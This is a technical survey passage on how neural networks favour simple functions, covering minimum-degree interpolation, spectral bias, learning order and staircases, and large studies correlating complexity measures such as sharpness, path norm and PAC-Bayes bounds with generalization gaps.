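Abbe and colleagues (2022), the source of the earlier example of two rules fitting the same data, tested this on 11-bit inputs. Three bits point to a position among the other eight, and the label is the majority vote of the three bits that start there. They held one of the eight bits at +1 during training and let it vary in testing. While the bit is +1, a product that contains it equals the same product without it, so both fit the training data equally well. A learner that always chooses the shorter product has an error (half the mean squared difference) equal to the bit's influence, which is the label function's Fourier weight on products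 that contain the bit. Fully connected networks and transformers had errors close to the influence for every bit. MLP-Mixer, which uses fully connected layers in place of attention, had larger errors and put as much weight on the held bit as on the constant term.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) extends this to other withheld regions. It defines the minimum-degree interpolator as the function that fits all the training data and, among such functions, minimizes the squared Fourier weight on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on. For the data (x₁, 0, b, b), this interpolator is the first-bit rule, even if the true rule is parity.

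Another example is learning the rule x₁x₂ from training data with no inputs where both bits are −1. The minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which matches the rule on all the training data but returns −3 instead of 1 on the withheld inputs. It has a lower degree than x₁x₂ but more terms and a larger sum of squared coefficients, so it is not simpler by every measure. In experiments with 15 bits, transformers learned almost exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1.

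The transformers also learned lower-degree functions instead of symmetric ones. One target was the sum of the 15 products of three neighbouring bits, with the bits arranged in a circle. Training excluded inputs whose first three bits were all −1. The symmetric rule has a short description, but the transformers replaced one of its products with a combination of products of fewer bits.

Abbe and colleagues prove this preference for low degree in random-feature models, which have one hidden layer with fixed random input weights, so training changes only the output weights. With d input bits, learning a product of k bits requires output weights with a squared norm of order dᵏ. For 15 input bits, that is about 15 for a single bit and 225 for a product of two. Because gradient descent from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data, it replaces long products with shorter ones wherever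 the shorter ones also fit.

A low-degree function that fits the training data can be very inaccurate on a small withheld region. For 15-bit parity, inputs with at most ten −1s make up 94% of the space. The lowest-degree function that fits parity on all of them has an average squared error of more than a million over the whole space, because it takes enormous values on the other 6%. When Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on such data, allowing fewer −1s in the training inputs reduced the learned coefficient on the product of all 15 bits and put more weight on products of fewer bits.

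The preference is not universal. It weakens with very large learning rates, and it can fade when a rule depends on many bits or when a transformer reads its input in one direction only, as language models do. It can also disappear when the inputs have more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer on x₁x₂ with values −1, 0 and 1, using only inputs where x₁ or x₂ was 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1, but the transformer's coefficients settled close to

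½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

The formula looks complicated, but on these inputs it simply returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂.

| | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Smaller of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Output at (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Output at (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Polynomial degree | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average output change when one input moves by 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |

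The learned function is the most complex of the three by degree and the simplest by average change. When the inputs are only −1 and 1, the smaller-of-two function is also the simplest by average change, but there the transformers learned x₁ + x₂ − 1, so neither measure predicts both results. Pushkin and colleagues also used a higher learning rate and longer training for this result. With the earlier learning rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps.

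The input encoding also affects whether random-feature models learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. Pushkin and colleagues prove that they do if the input values are equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. With ordinary numbers, the same models can fail to do so even when the target is constant. One model converged to 0.4x₁ + 0.6 when trained on the constant 1 with x₁ always equal to 1.

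### Matching the inputs to the question

A complexity score meant to predict a network's accuracy on similar data should be computed at test points or realistic variations of them. Whether a network has learned parity or the first-bit rule doesn't matter if every future input has the form (x₁, 0, b, b). Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm at test images tracked the generalization gap on all four image datasets they used. The norm is less reliable for individual images. Some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than correctly classified ones, since a network can be confident in a wrong answer.

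Complexity scores on the original data can be useless for predicting behaviour when the data shift. If the second bit changes from 0 to 1 and the last two stay equal, parity and the first-bit rule give opposite answers on every input. A researcher needs inputs from the region where the data might move, or at least the function's slopes in the directions that lead there. Withholding a region from training is the most direct test, but the experiments described here used short strings of symbols, and their results changed with the architecture, encoding and learning rate.

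A claim about the function itself requires measuring complexity over the whole input space, which is possible for a seven-bit rule. For images, an even average over all possible inputs is almost entirely an average over static. Any other average requires choosing how much each input counts, and that choice can reverse a ranking even on four bits. When all 16 inputs count equally, AND has an average sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 1 for the first-bit rule. If 1111 makes up half of the cases and the other 15 inputs share the rest equally, AND's average sensitivity rises to about 2.1, while the first-bit rule's stays at 1.

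## Order of learning as a definition of simplicity

Most of the complexity measures discussed so far depend on a choice made outside the training process, such as a programming language, an encoding or a set of inputs to average over. One way to avoid this choice is to call one function simpler than another if training reaches it earlier. Marty and colleagues use a version of this definition when they describe a simple model as one that a network learns quickly, from few examples.

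Researchers can apply the definition to photographs and text, where nobody can list every input, and it reflects the architecture, the optimizer and the data. But the definition makes "networks learn simple functions first" true by definition. If a network learned 20-bit parity before the first-bit rule, parity would count as the simpler function for that network, so no experiment could contradict the claim.

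The definition is also ambiguous. A researcher can train separate networks on functions f and g and compare how long each takes, or train a single network on a target that combines f and g and see which part it learns first. These two procedures can rank f and g in opposite orders.

### The observations behind the idea

Much of the early evidence came from image classifiers. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. They measured this with

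μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

I(F; Y) is the information, in bits, that the network's answer F gives about the correct label Y. I(F; Y | L) is the information F adds once the linear classifier's answer L is known. Suppose F and L are each right on 75% of examples from two equally common classes, so each gives 0.19 bits about Y. If they make the same mistakes, F adds nothing to L, and μ is 0.19 bits. If their mistakes are independent, F adds 0.14 bits, and μ is about 0.05 bits.

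In one task, the network had to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When it had just matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the label. An equally informative classifier with random mistakes accounted for 31%. The network then improved, but the part of its information that the linear classifier accounted for stayed level, even after the network had fitted all its training data.

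The 80% figure is probably somewhat high, because for this task Nakkiran and colleagues searched for the linear classifier that best matched the network at that moment. They also point out that the network's decision boundary may be very complex even in this early phase. Their result concerns only the part of the function that produces correct answers on the data.

Nakkiran and colleagues then conjectured that training passes through a series of functions g₁, g₂ and so on that are increasingly complex "under some measure of complexity". Without a fixed measure, the conjecture is too easy to satisfy. If each g is the network itself at some training step, and complexity is the number of steps, the conjecture holds for any network that keeps what it has learned. Their experiment avoided this problem by using the number of convolutional layers as the measure. A six-layer network accounted for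 72% of an 18-layer network's information at the corresponding stage, compared with 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. They acknowledge that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure, and that the right one may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, used frequency, a measure that doesn't have to be fitted to the network. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. When they moved the trained weights in random directions, the low-frequency parts of the function changed less. This suggests that low frequencies also need less precise weights, and this evidence about weight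 space doesn't depend on training time.

Later work found the same order in other settings. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found a preference for low frequencies in modern networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though this preference was sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same order with L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of the loss's curvature to choose each step.

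Other work describes the order of learning by which statistics of the data networks use. Biderman and colleagues summarize research in which networks first used differences between the classes' average inputs, then the covariances (how pairs of inputs vary together), then more complicated statistics. Language models show a similar progression. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), earlier research found that they initially behave like models that use only the frequencies of single words and word pairs, and then diverge from them.

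The order of learning is fairly stable across runs, as it must be to define simplicity. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) studies the finding that different networks learn examples in a similar order, and links it to the directions in which the data vary most. In linear regression, the error along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance of the inputs in that direction. Two networks trained on the same images could therefore share an order because they share the data, even if the early examples are not simpler in any other sense. The order is harder to explain this way in the Collatz models of Charton and Narayanan, which learned groups of numbers in the same order in 56 encodings.

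### Where the orders conflict

A claim about order needs a criterion for when a network has learned something. In a common approximation, the error on a component with frequency k and amplitude A after time t is

A · e^(−μₖ t)

where μₖ is the component's learning rate. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias as faster decay of the error at lower frequencies. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) predicts that learning time grows as k², so suppose μₖ = 1/k². Two components then take the following times:

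| | Frequency 1, amplitude 1 | Frequency 2, amplitude 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls to 5% of the amplitude | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Error falls to 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The network learns the low frequency first by relative error and the high frequency first by absolute error. Rahaman and colleagues used a relative criterion, dividing each learned amplitude by its target.

In other cases the target changes the order. *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) gives an example in which the part with frequency 5 converges faster than the part with frequency 1, because the target's energy lies mostly in the middle of the spectrum. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses networks that learn modular addition one frequency at a time. These networks learn the frequencies in order of the size of their coefficients in the input encoding, from largest to smallest, rather than in order of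 frequency.

The order of learning also depends on the architecture. The 2019 paper on convergence rates proves that very wide networks with one hidden layer and no biases can't represent odd frequencies. Such a network learns frequency 4 but never frequency 3, so frequency 4 would count as simpler. With biases, it learns odd frequencies about as fast as even ones, and lower frequencies again come first. The 2022 paper on activation functions derived from theory that a hat-shaped activation, which rises and then falls in straight lines, should remove the preference for low frequencies, and confirmed this in experiments. Similarly, Teney and colleagues found that learned wave-like activations greatly speed up training on modular addition.

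The shape of the data can weaken the tendency to learn low frequencies first. Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to fit waves along a flower-shaped curve, and the networks learned high frequencies more easily when the curve had more petals. The coordinates of a point on such a curve oscillate as the point moves along it, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve.

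Biderman and colleagues also note that learning low frequencies first differs from learning simple statistics, such as averages, first. A rule that returns 1 in the middle half of an input's range and 0 elsewhere has a low frequency, but both classes have the same average input, so a network needs their variances to tell them apart. A rule with eight alternating stripes has a higher frequency, but its class averages differ by the width of one stripe. Biderman and colleagues suggest that both orders might come from a simpler bias towards patterns that occur often in the training data, if frequent patterns tend to be simple, either in the world or because of how the data is collected.

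*Representation biases* (2025) reports that changing how common a feature is in the dataset can change which feature a network learns first, and that pretraining on the harder feature also reversed the order. If the simpler feature is the one learned first, collecting more examples of a feature can make it simpler. Reversing the order narrowed the gap between how strongly the network represented the easy and hard features but did not close it, so the easy feature had some advantage that learning order doesn't capture.

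### Staircases

Order of learning conflicts most clearly with Fourier degree on targets whose terms add one bit at a time. Abbe and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent can learn functions with this staircase property, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each bit is ±1.

A toy model shows why it helps. It has five weights and computes

(1 + w₁x₁)(1 + w₂x₂)(1 + w₃x₃)(1 + w₄x₄)(1 + w₅x₅)

When multiplied out, the coefficient on x₁x₂x₃ is w₁w₂w₃. Let every weight start at 0.01 and grow in proportion to how much it raises the average of output times target, which approximates the start of gradient descent. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, w₃ grows at the rate w₁w₂, which is 0.0001 at first, so learning is very slow. If the target also contains x₁ and x₁x₂, then w₁ grows at a rate of about 1 from the start. A larger w₁ speeds up w₂, and together they speed up w₃. The times for all the weights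 in a product to reach 1 are:

| Target | x₁x₂x₃ | x₄x₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Each product on its own | 99 | 4.6 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅ | 1.4 | 4.6 |

The three-bit product is much harder to learn than the two-bit product x₄x₅ when each is trained separately. In the combined target, the model learns the three-bit product first, because the target has lower-degree terms that build up to it but none that build up to x₄x₅. The two versions of the definition therefore give opposite answers about which product is simpler.

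The leap of a target function is the largest number of new bits a learner must pick up at once. It is 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone, 1 for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and 2 for the combined target in the table. Leap depends only on the target function, so a researcher can calculate it before training, and in this example it predicts learning time better than degree does. But it is a property of the whole target, so x₁x₂x₃ has no fixed score that applies wherever the product appears.

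When training starts from small weights, such steps often appear as plateaus in the loss. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies training that starts near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat. The weights stay near that point until they move away along an escape direction, and the loss then drops suddenly. The paper finds that in the first escape direction the deeper layers tend towards low rank, with one singular value much larger than the rest. The first step is therefore simple by effective rank, which is defined without reference to the order of learning.

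### When the later function is the simpler one

Grokking reverses the order of learning that program length would predict. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on division modulo 97, using 30% of the possible problems, or about 2,800 examples. The networks memorized the answers first and learned division later. Order of learning therefore ranks the memorized answers as simpler, even though division is far simpler by program length.

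Zhang and colleagues report that their effective degree, the weighted average of polynomial degrees along lines between data points, captured the transition. In their experiments on images, lower effective degree went with smaller generalization gaps, so the later function in grokking presumably has the lower degree too. Effective degree can disagree with learning order because its definition doesn't involve training time. Someone who defined simplicity by learning order could not describe grokking as a late move to a simpler function, as many people would want to.

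### Order over data

A network can also change which function it learns as the training set grows. Marty and colleagues studied this in March 2026 by training a network to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In one setup, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave the right answer 75% of the time. The theory predicts that the network will use whichever rule has the shorter two-part code, where one part describes the rule and the other corrects its predictions. The correcting part grows with the number of training examples. The colour rule leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, and the shape rule leaves none. If the shape rule took 1,000 bits more to describe, it would become the shorter option at about 1,230 examples (1,000/0.81).

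In a second setup, the shape indicated the wrong label for 15% of images, and each image had an extra column of pixels at its edge. This column held one of 100 patterns, and the pattern and colour together determined the label. A network that memorized the patterns could therefore do better than one that relied on shape. The theory predicts that networks use the shape at moderate N and the patterns at large N, and that the switch happens at a larger N when there are more patterns.

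Marty and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on datasets of many sizes and recorded the sizes at which the networks switched the feature they relied on. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas an ideal compressor would switch all at once.

The result is less independent of learning order than it looks. Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of a rule by training networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and adding up the extra loss on new examples until the networks had learned the feature. A feature that took many examples to learn received a high complexity score, so this is also an order-of-learning measure, with examples in place of steps.

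But the prediction isn't true by definition, because the researchers measured each feature alone and then predicted what networks would do when several features competed. The number of edge patterns, which they set before training, is also a complexity measure. The experiment supports the claim that a feature's accuracy and how hard it is to learn together determine whether a network uses it. It gives much less support to the claim that networks prefer short programs, since a short program that networks find hard to learn, such as one for parity on many bits, would get a high complexity score. All the networks were also small and of one type, because estimating description length this way takes a lot of compute.

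Order over data and order over time coincide roughly when a network sees each example once, because the number of steps is then proportional to the number of examples. When the network passes over the same data many times, they can come apart:

| | Over time, fixed dataset | Over dataset size, trained until improvement stops |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing individual examples | Late when labels are noisy, early in grokking | Early |
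| A simple rule learned early | The network tends to keep it | The network may abandon it |

Memorizing N labels takes about N bits, so with few examples it has a shorter description than any structured rule, and Marty and colleagues call it the rational solution in that case. During training, however, networks often learn the structure before they memorize. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits, the network fitted the true labels after about 200 steps and the noise later. The linear part of Nakkiran's networks also survived to the end of training, whereas Marty's networks relied less on the digit's shape once they had enough data to use the edge patterns. Which function counts as simpler therefore depends on whether the order of learning is measured in training steps or in examples.

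### Making the order a real test

Learning order can test a claim about simplicity if the complexity measure is independent of learning order. A researcher would choose the measure before training, use it to rank several functions, and predict the order in which networks will learn them. Frequency is such a measure because researchers can calculate it from the target function. The claim that networks learn low frequencies first is therefore empirical, and the evidence supports it for standard ReLU networks but contradicts it for networks with hat activations.

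Predicting learning times is a stronger test than predicting the order of learning. The k² rule, for instance, implies that frequency 10 should take 25 times as long to learn as frequency 2. Paren points out that predictions can also be made in advance for parity rules, because theorists have proved how hard parities are for learners that only use averages over the data, and the difficulty rises with the number of bits in the parity.

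The prediction also has to separate functions that a network learns slowly from functions that it can't represent. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) makes this distinction for linear models. It proves that one frequency is learned before another only when an upper bound on the first frequency's learning time is below a lower bound on the second's. For pairs whose bounds overlap, the theorem doesn't determine the order.

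A researcher can guess the learning order of two functions correctly half the time, but five functions have 120 possible orders, so guessing the whole sequence correctly is unlikely. The functions should have equal amplitudes, and their features should appear equally often in the data, or the test may only measure those differences. Training a separate network on each function removes the staircase effect.

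The most informative functions are those that the measures rank differently. On four bits, average sensitivity predicts that networks learn AND before the rule that returns the first bit, and Fourier degree predicts the reverse. The criterion for success also has to be fixed in advance, because it can change the order. A network that always returns 0 is right on 15 of the 16 inputs for AND, so under a criterion of 90% accuracy it could count as having learned AND without using its input. If the criterion is a small error relative to the variance of the target, the network has to fit the one input where AND returns 1, and it may well learn the first-bit rule first.

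## Large correlation studies of complexity and generalization

In the largest tests of the claim that simpler functions generalize better, researchers train thousands of networks and compute dozens of complexity measures for each one. They can then compare the measures directly, because each one gives a ranking of the same networks.

### Scoring a ranking

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares two rankings by going through every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher complexity score also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller gap. The formula is

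τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs)

A τ of 1 means the rankings match, −1 means one reverses the other, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The four hypothetical networks below differ in depth and in batch size, the number of examples gradient descent uses for each step.

| Network | Layers | Batch size | Complexity score | Generalization gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
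| A | 2 | 32 | 50 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 128 | 40 | 16 |
| C | 8 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 128 | 10 | 10 |

Of the six pairs, A and B disagree because A has the higher score but the smaller gap, and C and D also disagree. The other four pairs agree, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

This result is positive even though the measure always ranks networks correctly when only depth differs and incorrectly when only batch size differs. To expose such failures, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) added a second score, Ψ, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They compute τ only among networks that differ in a single setting, average the results for that setting, and then average over all the settings. In the example, depth gets 1 and batch size gets −1, so Ψ is 0.

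They illustrate the difference between τ and Ψ with a hypothetical measure that tracks depth perfectly and ranks networks of equal depth at random. On their networks, it would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

### More than 10,000 convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimizer. Three options for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each combination. Repeat runs and a second dataset of house-number photographs brought the total above 10,000 networks. They then computed more than 40 complexity measures.

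Jiang and colleagues designed much of their study to keep measures from predicting the generalization gap too easily. After a fixed number of steps, faster-learning networks fit the training data more closely, and the training loss alone can then predict the gap, so they stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01. They also avoided data augmentation, which trains networks on altered copies of the images. Networks trained this way generalize better but often can't fit their data completely, so a measure could do well just by detecting augmentation. Because rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes, they merged the normalization layers into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure.

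They measured sharpness by searching for the largest change to the weights that keeps the training error at or below 10%. The smaller this change, the sharper the minimum. One version measures the change to each weight relative to that weight's size. A related measure, the PAC-Bayes bound, limits the average error of networks made by adding random noise to the trained weights. It is low when the weights are small and tolerate a lot of noise. The spectral bound depends mainly on the most that each layer can stretch its input, multiplied across all layers.

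As a benchmark, they also ranked the networks by their true gaps after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| True gap plus noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
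| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |

The best sharpness measure ranks about 74% of pairs correctly. Jiang and colleagues say that this measure beats the noisy copy of the true gap, which is correct for Ψ but not for τ. The spectral bound ranks about 77% of pairs incorrectly.

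Dropout partly explains why the norms fail. More dropout usually reduces the generalization gap, but in these networks it was associated with larger weights, so the networks that generalized better looked more complex by these measures. The number of weights fails because the deeper and wider networks, which have more weights, generalized better.

Jiang and colleagues also scored seven rules of thumb, such as "deeper networks have smaller gaps" and "more dropout means a smaller gap". Each rule depends on one training setting and not on the trained network. The rules average a Ψ of 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the best sharpness measure. The comparison is a little unfair to sharpness, because people derived the rules from earlier experiments on similar networks. Still, a measure can evidently have a high Ψ just by reflecting the training settings.

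A setting may change both the measure and the gap even if the measure has no effect on the gap. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much information a measure's ranking of two networks gives about which has the larger gap, given up to two of their settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054 and the noisy copy of the true gap scored 0.164. A measure can score above 0 by ranking networks backwards, as the spectral bound mostly does, and it scored 0.036. The test also cannot hold all seven settings fixed, because then nothing would be left to vary. Jiang and colleagues describe Ψ as only a small step towards identifying causes.

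### Failures that averages hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to the averaging. They argue that a theory of generalization should hold across all the settings it claims to cover, so its worst result matters more than its average. In the four-network example, the measure's error rate averages 50%, but it is 0% when depth changes and 100% when batch size changes.

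"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" tested 24 measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers, varying the learning rate, depth, width, dataset and number of training examples. Each test, called an environment, compares two groups of ten networks, and the groups differ in one setting. Networks within a group differ only in their random seeds. Comparing each network in one group with each in the other gives 100 comparisons per environment. A measure's error in an environment is the share of comparisons where it is higher for the network with the smaller generalization gap, with more weight on comparisons where the gaps differ more. The study made about 1.6 million comparisons in total.

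Every one of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it was always wrong. This is a harsh standard, because a single bad environment among thousands decides the result. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the error that a measure stays below in 90% of environments, and break the results down by setting:

- When the number of training examples changed, most measures were right, although some bounds based on weight norms grew with more data, mainly in small, shallow networks.
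- When the learning rate changed, norm-based measures did better than the others.
- When depth changed, many measures were wrong in most environments. A PAC-Bayes measure did well for the change from three layers to four and failed completely for the change from four to five.
- When width changed, every measure had a worst-case error close to 100%.

Width is difficult partly because changing it hardly affected the generalization gap. The networks already had far more weights than they needed, and only 328 of the 4,000 width environments had a difference in the gap larger than the noise between random seeds. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out this kind of noise, so some of their scores for width may reflect differences between seeds.

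The two studies also disagree about depth. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than a coin flip on average when depth changed, while several of Jiang's measures did well. The networks differed in several ways, including that most of Jiang's used dropout and none of Dziugaite's did. The ranking of measures therefore depends on which networks a researcher trains, just as correlations between measures depended on which random networks were in the sample.

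### Sharpness in later models and the limits of tight bounds

Sharpness did best in 2019, but it has done worse on some newer models. Zhang and colleagues examined versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, that other researchers had trained further on ImageNet photographs. Among models trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, the sharper models had smaller gaps. They note that this agrees with earlier work, including *A modern look at the relationship between sharpness and generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023). A positive correlation among small convolutional networks therefore doesn't carry over to large pretrained ones.

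According to Zhang and Louis, *Fantastic generalization measures are nowhere to be found* (Gastpar and colleagues, 2023) showed that no bound on the generalization gap can be tight in every case when networks have many more weights than they need.

In the three-bit example from the first section, a network has fitted the answers for five of the eight inputs, and all eight are equally likely. If the true rule is the one the network learned, its error is 0. If the true rule gives the opposite answers on the other three inputs, its error is 3/8, or 37.5%. The network and its training data are the same in both cases, so any measure computed from them is also the same. A bound that always holds must therefore be at least 37.5%, which is far too high in the first case. A tighter bound requires assuming that some rules are more likely than others. A simplicity measure can supply such an assumption,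 but its accuracy then depends on whether the real rules are simple by that measure.

Tight bounds can also be uninformative. Zhang and Louis examined a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues, who argue that it is tight enough to explain generalization. The bound compresses the network, then adds a complexity term to the compressed network's training error. Zhang and Louis found that this training error was large and came close to the test error as the dataset grew. The complexity term barely changed with dataset size on either CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits. The bound is therefore tight mostly because compression raises the training error so much, and it gives little information about the original network's complexity.

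### Measures that move while accuracy stays the same

Zhang and Louis also tested stability directly. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing with between 100 and 50,000 examples, and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate. The test error was similar in all three cases, but the path norm was not:

| Optimizer and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows | Path norm after the network fits all its training data |
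|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily | Falls slowly |
| Adam, 0.01 | Is near 0.1 and moves both up and down | Rises |
| Adam, 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls about ten-thousandfold | Rises moderately |

The path norm also responds inconsistently to scrambled labels, which make a dataset more complex. When Zhang and Louis used momentum and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as they scrambled more labels, but it rose with a learning rate of 0.1.

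To measure the instability, Zhang and Louis took pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point and recorded how much each measure differed within a pair. The path norm typically differed by a factor of about 2.9, the standard PAC-Bayes measure by 1.7, and a PAC-Bayes version that scales the noise to each weight's size by 1.09. Products of layer norms typically differed by a factor of 10²⁰ or more. The number of weights was perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on the training recipe, but it ranked Jiang's networks backwards. They acknowledge that stability alone doesn't make a measure good.

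A critic can reply that different optimizers may learn different functions, and a good measure should reflect this. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images can be wrong on different images, and one function can be much more complex than the other. Zhang and Louis's own explanation partly supports this reply. In linear regression, how a given weight norm grows with the amount of data depends on which fitting solution the training method selects. They suggest that the path norm may behave similarly, in which case its reversals would reflect real differences in the solutions that training favors.

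Zhang and Louis's cleanest test changes the weights while keeping the function exactly the same. In some networks with normalization layers, multiplying all the weights by a positive number has no effect on the output. They prove that such a network computes the same function at every step of two training runs, an ordinary one and one with an exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay. The second run's weights grow by a constant factor per step relative to the first run's. With a factor of 1.0005, they are about 150 times as large after 10,000 steps. In experiments on handwritten digits, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error hardly changed. This extends the rescaling argument about sharpness to measures that researchers had considered more reliable.

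### PAC-Bayes measures and dataset difficulty

The standard PAC-Bayes measure is less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but it has a different weakness. Its formula is

√( (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n )

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, σ is the amount of noise the weights tolerate, n is the number of training examples and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. The difficulty of the dataset can affect the result only through ‖w‖ and σ. Zhang and Louis trained the same network on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The test errors differed clearly, and they fell fastest with more data on digits and slowest on photographs. The measure was nearly the same for all three datasets.

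They recommend a different bound, which Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020. It starts from P, the probability that a network with random weights gives the right answer on every training example. For a task with two classes, the error rate ε of a random function that fits the data satisfies, with high probability,

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1)

δ and γ are two small probabilities of failure. With 10,000 examples and both probabilities set to 1%, the bound on the error is 6.9% if P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If each label is chosen by a coin toss and random networks match the labels only by chance, P is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is 50%.

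This bound turns the random-weights claim into a prediction about generalization. If random networks often compute simple functions, P is relatively high for data that follow a simple rule, so the bound is low. In the experiments, the bound ranked the three datasets correctly and rose smoothly as more labels were scrambled.

Zhang and Louis also tested the measures by rearranging the pixels of handwritten digits in a two-class task. In one test, they applied the same rearrangement to every image. This does not affect what a fully connected network can learn, because it has a separate weight for each pixel. It does make the task harder for a convolutional network like ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels. In the other test, they shuffled the pixels of the training and test images independently, which destroys nearly all the useful information.

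| Images | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound | ResNet-50: test error | ResNet-50: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0.03 | 0.142 | 0.014–0.025 | 0.101 |
| Same rearrangement for all | about 0.03 | 0.142 | 0.041–0.060 | 0.170 |
| Shuffled independently | 0.49–0.50 | 0.532 | 0.44–0.46 | 0.504 |

The bound followed the test error in every row. For the fully connected network on independently shuffled images, the path norm ranged from 0.105 to 6.632, depending on the optimizer and when training stopped. Some of these values were lower than those for the original images. For ResNet-50, the path norm ranged from 0.016 to about 3,375.

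Zhang and Louis acknowledge most of the bound's limits. The bound can't explain why one optimizer generalizes better than another, because it doesn't depend on the optimizer. Their method of estimating P is based on infinitely wide networks, so it leaves out feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal features to the data. The bound also applies to a random function that fits the data, not to the particular trained network people use.

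The bound is also the same for every network of the same architecture that fits the same data. It therefore measures how well an architecture suits a dataset, and it can't be used to compare the complexity of two learned functions.

### Effective degree

The effective degree of Zhang and colleagues, who are a different group from Zhang and Louis, does score individual functions. The polynomial that they fit along each line between data points has the form

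P = c₀ + c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + … + c_K·T_K

where T_k is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree k. There are two versions of the score:

effective degree = Σ k·|c_k|

normalized effective degree = Σ k·|c_k| / Σ |c_k|

For example, the polynomial 0.6 + 0.3T₁ + 0.1T₄ has an effective degree of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 under both versions. If the network's output were ten times as large, the first version would give 7 and the second would still give 0.7.

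Effective degree can reverse the order given by ordinary degree. The straight line T₁ has an ordinary and effective degree of 1, so by effective degree it is more complex than the degree-4 polynomial above. Zhang and colleagues prove that averaging the ordinary degree of polynomials over random lines preserves the order given by ordinary degree. They chose the weighted score instead because tiny high-degree terms, which can come from errors in the fit, would dominate the ordinary degree.

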